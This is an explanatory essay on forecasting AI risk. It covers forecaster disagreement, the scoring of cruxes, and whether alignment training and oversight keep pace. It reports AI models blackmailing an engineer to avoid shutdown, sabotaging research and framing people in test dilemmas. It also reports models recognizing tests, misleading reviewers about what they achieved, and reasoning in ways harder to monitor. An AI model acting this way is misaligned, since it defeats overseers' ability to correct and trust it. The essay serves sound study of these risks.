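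But differences in definition explain little of the gap between the third row and the last two. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, not just the 90th percentile, which should make the AI Futures dates later. The panel's milestone, however, covers "every" occupation, so a single difficult one can delay it for years. The AI Futures dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and the panel's dates exclude any probability that panelists gave to the milestone coming after 2100 or never. Both conditions make the dates earlier. The panel also answered half a year before METR's report, which helped bring Lifland's forecast forward by more than two years.

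The choice of milestone shifts the AI Futures forecasters' date by perhaps a year, because they expect an AI that is superhuman at research to acquire the remaining skills quickly. Tadepalli calls that step the main crux for superintelligence. People with long timelines think it will be slow and could take decades, separating the second row from the third, because AI will need data from fields where feedback is scarce and success is hard to score. How much of the gap comes from definitions therefore depends on how far one assumes skill at AI research carries over to everything else. METR's data from Anthropic concern AI research, so they provide almost no evidence about that.

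## Can people who disagree about AI risk find the questions that divide them?

Forecasters who roughly agree on when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree enormously about whether it will destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has made the most direct attempts to find out why. It organised the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war and also made forecasts about AI.

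### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 169 experts and superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

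The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that danger. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

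In percentage points, the groups are much further apart on AI than on nuclear war, but the ratio between their extinction estimates is nearly the same for both risks. This suggests that part of the disagreement has nothing to do with AI. It could come from a general difference in outlook, or arise because people who think a danger is large are more likely to specialise in it.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

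### Who was right about the near term

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
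| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. But anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong on all four results, so they are not independent tests.

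The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts on that topic less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

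The institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. This is a fairly weak test because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends. A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and accuracy on such questions is little evidence of who would foresee an abrupt change.

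### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had not seen the best arguments for AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

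The project had 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and argued their case well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants debated online, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with someone from the other group.

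The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. One participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 per cent after giving more weight to that kind of takeover.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

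Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments much as the other side would have put them. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in adversarial collaborations whether beliefs had shifted, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

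### Scoring a crux by the expected change in belief

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, almost all about events before 2030. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The team calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

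Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She gives a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 per cent, and if not, it will fall to 15.7 per cent. The average size of the change is

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The possible changes to a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to zero, as they do here (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20). Someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. One sceptic realised this during the project. They saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they immediately raised it tenfold.

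The study's actual score, the "value of information", uses logarithms. Write C for the event, U for the catastrophe, and D for the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's question scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would score 0.217, so her question scores about 2 per cent of the maximum. That would put it among the best questions for the concerned group. Using a share of the maximum makes comparisons fairer, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't expect to learn much in absolute terms.

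### The best crux they found

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The study's typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

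| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The study combined the two chances in the last row into a single chance of about 22 per cent. The expected gap in 2030 is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, learning the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement by 5.35 per cent.

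All of that narrowing comes from the disagreement in the last row. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15 per cent it would be 20.9. If two people think an answer equally likely, the question can't be expected to narrow the gap between them in percentage points. A strong crux for 2030 therefore has to be a question that the two sides predict very differently now and whose answer would change their estimates a lot. Some pairs came closer. The same question would close 23 per cent of the disagreement between a sceptic who gave METR's finding a 1 per cent chance and a concerned participant who gave it 55 per cent.

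Several popular topics were of little use as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate on learning whether American economic growth had averaged 4 per cent, or whether the government had required companies to test AI systems before deployment. A question about AI solving novel mathematical problems was only slightly more useful, and AI has since solved some famous ones.

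Other questions mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1 per cent. Some answers would widen the disagreement. If respected alignment researchers had not become less worried by 2030, concerned participants would become more worried, and most sceptics would ignore it.

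The rankings are uncertain, because each group had only eleven members and conditional forecasts are hard to make. One question asked about two accidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk given such accidents was 37 per cent after ten minutes' thought, but 17 per cent after about an hour. With more thought, the group treated such accidents as a reason to lower its estimate of the risk instead of raising it.

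### Questions that branch

The collaboration scored each crux separately, although several surprises together could change someone's mind far more than any one alone. The institute's other method can represent such combinations. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build trees of forecasting questions in which each branch assumes the answers to earlier questions.

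Here is an invented example. A forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and starts with the question of whether an AI will evade shutdown by 2028:

- **No (75 per cent likely):** the risk falls to 6 per cent.
- **Yes (25 per cent likely):** the risk rises to 22 per cent. The next question is whether governments will fail to respond by 2030.
  - **They fail (40 per cent likely):** the risk rises to 40 per cent.
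  - **They respond (60 per cent likely):** the risk falls to 10 per cent.

The second question makes a difference of 30 points in the branch where an AI has evaded shutdown, but it might matter little if none had. Unlike a flat list, a tree shows when a question becomes worth asking.

The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Its final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast that outcome and answer the four nearer-term questions the study found most informative.

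People still have to accept the same branches for a tree to work. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people often build their models from different parts, so a list of shared questions may miss what matters to them. For example, the question about a theoretical solution to alignment is central to one group's model but seems to be absent from the other's. This is structural uncertainty, as in the dispute between the fire models.

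### A larger panel

The institute's newest project is much bigger and follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes monthly surveys of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about what they expect from AI and why. The panel started publishing in November 2025 and is due to run for three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would judge AI progress in 2030, but its first results mistakenly presented the answers as probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress. The institute corrected the text after readers objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

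The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median forecast for such an event by 2050 was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

The survey also treated the speed of AI progress as a possible crux. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of causing the deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow scenario, and a 10 per cent chance in the rapid one.

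A forecaster who agrees with both figures and thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 per cent. Learning which scenario came true would move that estimate up or down by 4 points, which is worth about 7 per cent of the maximum value-of-information score. The best question for 2030 in the earlier study was worth 2.4 per cent to the median concerned participant. The comparison favours the scenarios, because it leaves out moderate progress and each scenario combines many developments. But it suggests that forecasters would learn more from a broad change in the pace of AI than from any single test result. The institute's summary gives these forecasts only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters would agree with them if both groups assumed rapid progress.

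### Distant cruxes or different outlooks?

Perhaps the short-run questions failed because the groups' real disagreement is about what happens long after 2030. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought AI would probably beat humans at over 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to resist automation, robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to be slow to adopt AI.

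Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement when they asked about the next thousand years and about a wider set of severe outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
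| Any of the severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing comes from broadening the outcome and the rest from lengthening the period. The groups disagree far more about whether a disaster this century would end humanity than about timing. The step from famine to extinction is similarly important in the nuclear estimates. Some of the agreement in the lower rows is superficial, though, because the groups fear different things. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group did to a large drop in well-being caused by human misuse of AI.

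Alternatively, the groups may differ in general outlook, in which case no short list of questions would settle the matter. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct, while concerned participants argued that survival requires many things to go right. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something much more intelligent. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The similar ratios for nuclear war and AI in the 2022 tournament also fit this explanation.

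The 2026 panel's forecasts fit this explanation less well. If superforecasters were simply less inclined than experts to believe in dramatic change, they should have given lower odds of a major AI accident and a later date for AI that outperforms professionals, but they did neither. They seem to doubt extinction specifically, which is a narrower disagreement than one about how the world works.

The figure of 5 per cent also makes short-run evidence look weaker than it is. If METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25 per cent. The ratio would fall from 250 to 25, closing about 40 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The expected effect is small mainly because the median sceptic gives such a finding only a 1 per cent chance. If METR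 made no such finding by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median would fall only to about 23 per cent.

These figures depend on people reacting as they predicted, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were responding.

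## Which AI assumptions can be tested, and where does the comparison with nuclear winter fail?

A question that divides two camps is useful only if someone can answer it. Much of the dispute about AI risk depends on three assumptions: that good behaviour taught in training will carry over to new situations, that AI will speed up its own development so much that nobody can properly check it, and that institutions will respond in time. The first bears on Carlsmith's third premise, and the last largely decides his fifth. All three concern the future, so the practical problem is finding relevant evidence that can be measured now.

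### Does good behaviour carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe attempts to train this out of Claude. Their main score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, averaged over three tests that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several sets of training text on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. (A token is a word or part of one.)

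| Added training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice in the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps to think it through, which is quite unlike the tests. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that imitated the tests. It also produced the best results in a broader automated audit, where training on the imitations brought little improvement. Two models could therefore both score about 1 per cent on the tests and behave differently elsewhere.

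The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. It was trained on imitations of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. Even a trivial change could matter, as in one test where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

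OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the stage in which it learns to reason. The effects tended to disappear after that stage, and they did not carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. In Anthropic's experiments the benefits survived later training, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness. The two studies differ in the model, the documents and the later training, so nobody can tell which difference matters. The laboratories could carry out a small intercomparison of their models by exchanging documents and repeating the runs.

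The result may also depend on what a model learned much earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on earlier. Good behaviour in the training examples therefore doesn't show which values a model will apply to a new case.

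In December, Lindsey (2026), who studies how models work internally at Anthropic, judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than an experiment, but it draws on newer models than the May study did and is unflattering to Lindsey's employer. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. So some training does carry over, but developers can't yet rely on it.

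### What tests on present models can show about later ones

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If training stops working when the AI in the story has another name, that already casts doubt on the claim that the training carries over widely. A perfect score could have several explanations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had recognised them as tests.

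The number of trials also limits what testing can show. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, 1,000 trials without misbehaviour rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million. The result applies only to situations like those in the trials.

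Any such sample leaves out the situations that matter most, those in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these "dangerous inputs". Nobody can safely test an AI on them, so good behaviour has to carry over from safe cases to dangerous ones the first time. An Anthropic researcher, evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent if later models will face dangerous inputs and current ones mostly don't.

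*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, says that even optimists expect monitoring to fail eventually, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and several methods may fail at the same time.

Researchers can test whether results from one AI model hold for a larger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that their best fixes for problems such as deception also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Fire modellers similarly check a program against laboratory fires before applying it to fires kilometres across. In both cases, something new may happen at full scale.

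A better measurement would use a fixed set of unfamiliar situations, chosen before training starts and kept from the people training the models. An outside group would then record how much worse each new generation of models behaves in these situations than in familiar ones. If the gap widened as models improved, that would be a reason to raise the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, while a shrinking gap would be a reason to lower it, unless the models had merely become better at spotting tests.

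### Can oversight keep up?

Whether AI outruns oversight depends on how fast each advances, so measuring AI progress alone can't settle it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of computer-security tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

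One way to put the two speeds on a single scale is to divide the time a safety review takes by the doubling time. For a review of six months, that gives:

- 8 months per doubling: 0.75 doublings, so the tasks are 1.7 times as long when the review ends
- 4.7 months: 1.3 doublings, or 2.4 times as long
- 3.6 months, METR's recent figure for mainly software tasks: 1.7 doublings, or 3.2 times as long

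A halved doubling time would leave reviewers no further behind if they could work twice as fast, and AI may help them do that. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that read the literature, propose a training method and try it out in about half an hour on a single chip. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This is good evidence that AI can speed up part of safety research. It is weak evidence about problems whose solutions are hard to check, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public tests can measure.

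Reviewing AI work is one of those harder problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write accounts that convince a reviewer they have achieved something when they haven't. Some AI reviewers were convinced even when they had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

Monitoring may be getting harder. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers could measure oversight directly by planting misbehaviour and recording the share that a monitor catches in each generation of models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but this estimate doesn't measure whether oversight is keeping up.

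### Do institutions respond in time?

The relevant measure here is delay, and computer security provides the best data on it. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems. This shows that a company can react to a risk before the damage occurs, but not whether the extra time was enough.

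*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that finding a flaw in software is only one stage of repairing it. The developer has to write and release a fix, and then thousands of organisations have to find and update their own systems. Attackers can exploit the published flaw in the meantime. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations install fixes, the number of open flaws grows. Researchers could track this monthly by comparing how long it takes for most systems to have the fix with how long it takes for a working attack to appear.

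Attacks are also getting cheap. According to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, an attack using some of the cheaper AI models can cost as little as $50 to $100. The bulletin adds that some central banks have reportedly questioned banks about their exposure. This is a response, but it doesn't by itself fix any weaknesses.

Such delays are only indirect evidence for Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns what people would do after AI had caused a disaster. Installing software updates is routine, and a government facing a rogue AI might act much faster, or be unable to act at all. The famine studies rely on similarly indirect evidence, because past export bans followed far smaller shortages than a nuclear winter would cause.

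### A risk model with its numbers on show

The non-profit SaferAI has built models of AI-assisted cybercrime in which readers can inspect every input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them, which follow the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The most detailed one covers a ransomware attack in which criminals copy and encrypt a small company's data and demand payment.

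1. **Choose a scenario.** The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations that were realistic and in which AI seemed likely to help.
2. **Split it into factors.** Yearly damage is the number of criminal groups × attacks per group × the chance of success × damage per successful attack. The chance of success is itself a product of steps, such as breaking in and spreading to other machines.
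3. **Estimate the damage without AI.** Ten groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The team used two sets of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.
5. **Ask experts about the effect of AI.** For each factor, experts estimated its value if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence in that range, then discussed the answers and revised them.
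6. **Combine the answers.** A computer draws values from the experts' ranges, multiplies them and repeats this many times.

In the last step, each draw takes all its values from one expert. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which weakened Bates's simulation.

The team also checked the third step against outside data. The step's figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to everyone in the business, that comes to roughly $600 million, while an outside estimate put all ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals agree only loosely, and the first assumes that all the criminals earn about the same. Estimates of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there are no yearly totals to compare them with.

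The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to how the estimates were made. Only the small-company scenario used human experts, nine of the 43 the team approached. For the rest, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists. These simulated experts sometimes gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the original data, so the ranges excluded the most expensive cases and lowered the average.

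Because the ranges are published, readers can run a simple parameter sweep. The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for the small-company scenario with the best AI of late 2025.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Chance of running malicious code | 10% | 61% | 92% | 9 |
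| Chance of breaking in | 18% | 66% | 93% | 5 |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 45% | 70% | 86% | 1.9 |

Because the factors multiply, changing only the number of groups from its low to its high value raises the expected damage 16-fold, while a better estimate of how attackers spread through a network would change it at most twofold. A police survey of active groups might therefore be more useful than another technical test. Across all nine models, though, none of the four main factors accounted for most of the uncertainty.

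The weakest part of the risk model is its link to benchmarks. It ties the size of a ransom payment to Cybench because the benchmark's cryptography puzzles are taken to indicate how well an AI could encrypt a victim's files. Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size probably depends little on either of the benchmarks they use. Scores also stop rising once an AI can do every task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that benchmarks close to that limit had failed to show a large gap between two AI models' ability to develop attacks. A risk estimate tied to such a benchmark would stop rising even as AI became more dangerous.

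The model also holds defences constant. If AI made ransomware more profitable, more criminals would take it up and companies would spend more on security, so several factors would change together. Experts could allow for such reactions if asked only for the total yearly damage, but then nobody could see where two experts disagreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. For now, the model is best used to find where experts disagree.

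### Other stress tests

Running rival models on common inputs can expose a flawed formula only if the models use different formulas. SaferAI's human and simulated experts answered the same questions about small companies. Their probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The comparison revealed disagreement about inputs but couldn't reveal a flaw in the formula, because both panels used the same one.

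*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who favoured using several models with different structures. Agreement between such models on which precaution helps most may matter more than agreement on the amount of damage. Two models could differ tenfold on yearly losses and still both rank better backups above staff training. A company with a limited budget could then choose between the two without knowing which loss estimate is right.

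Opponents can also design a test together. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 did this for broad questions about AI and had little effect on the disagreement. The method might work better on narrower disputes. For example, a developer and its critics could agree in advance on which unfamiliar situations to use to test whether a model's good behaviour carries over, since that test would take weeks rather than years.

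For such a test, both sides must agree on a resolution rule before they see the result. The 2022 forecasting tournament had such rules, so the organisers could later score its forecasts. AI companies' safety policies are often vaguer. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, because people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. A California law comes closer to a usable rule because it defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

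Expert judgement also needs checking. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore probably overconfident, but the test doesn't show which experts were right. Checking calibration requires questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating panels of simulated experts before anyone uses them in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues also see a difficulty in using AI systems as simulated experts to estimate the danger of AI systems.

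Researchers can also test a risk model in parts. They already run trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with and without AI, and they could compare the results with the model's prediction for that step. Jackson and colleagues also propose recording the evidence behind every assumption and reviewing the model after any important change, such as the release of a much stronger AI, instead of only on fixed dates.

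### Where the comparison misleads

Forecasts of AI risk can change the risk itself, because developers and governments may act on them, whereas a forecast of nuclear winter doesn't change how soot rises and falls. Suppose a forecaster announces a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the precautions that follow reduce it to 5 per cent. Had the forecaster announced 5 per cent, nobody would have acted and the risk would have stayed at 20. Either forecast becomes wrong once people believe it. The forecaster can avoid this by giving both figures, one with precautions and one without. People who survive the century still couldn't tell whether a frightening forecast had been mistaken or had prompted the precautions that prevented a catastrophe.

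Unlike a smoke plume sampled by an aircraft, an AI system can also react to being measured, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it recognised that it was being tested.

A second difference is that AI risk has no agreed equations. The Rutgers–Colorado and Los Alamos groups accept the same laws of heat and air movement, so researchers could trace their dispute to the fires. In AI risk, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus even on what kind of diagram should show how a capability leads to harm. Weather forecasters can weight rival models by their past accuracy, but no AI catastrophe has occurred to test models against. A model intercomparison will therefore probably work less well for AI than for the climate.

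Evidence also arrives much faster for AI than for nuclear winter. Nuclear winter researchers can't burn a city as a test and must wait for large wildfires, while new AI models appear every few weeks and can be tested immediately. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time almost by half within three months. Forecasters can therefore learn quickly whether they are wrong about near-term progress. But AI evidence also goes out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 was already an old model when Anthropic published its experiments on it, whereas a survey of the fuel in Indian offices would still be useful in ten years. Even frequent testing doesn't provide the decisive experiment, in which a very capable AI has a real chance to take control.

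Ignoring these differences can do practical harm. The comparison may suggest that AI risk is a fixed quantity that research will eventually reveal, when much of it depends on choices that developers have not yet made. It may also make invented numbers seem more credible by associating them with physics. Workshop participants warned that a very detailed model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy.

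### Where it still helps

The contrast with physics applies only to the middle of the nuclear chain. Whether a war starts, whether exporters keep selling grain and whether survivors organise themselves all depend on people who can react to forecasts. A government that stores food because a study predicted famine changes the outcome. The largest disagreements about nuclear extinction concern those human steps, where nuclear risk and AI risk are most alike.

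Splitting a gap between estimates into the contributions of separate factors doesn't require physics. The method worked as well for the estimates by Carlsmith's reviewers as for the soot estimates. It also shows that people in both fields tend to wrongly count studies as independent when they share an input or a list of premises.

Secrecy is another similarity. AI companies keep their strongest models and much of their data secret, as governments do with their target lists. In cybercrime, attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues report support for a partial remedy, in which everyone can see a risk model's broad findings but only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. Publishing an estimate of the smoke a war plan would produce, without its targets, would follow the same principle. Workshop participants also pointed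 to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which was set up because companies hesitated to give such information directly to their regulator.

SaferAI prefers a comparison with nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study became the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a severe reactor accident from the failures of individual parts. It is an encouraging precedent for writing down uncertain numbers and letting others correct them. But AI has no equivalent of the pumps and valves that engineers could list and check for how often each one failed. An estimate of AI risk also depends on how the people responsible for containing a failure would respond. This makes it closer to an estimate for nuclear winter, which depends on what people would do after a disaster that nobody has seen.
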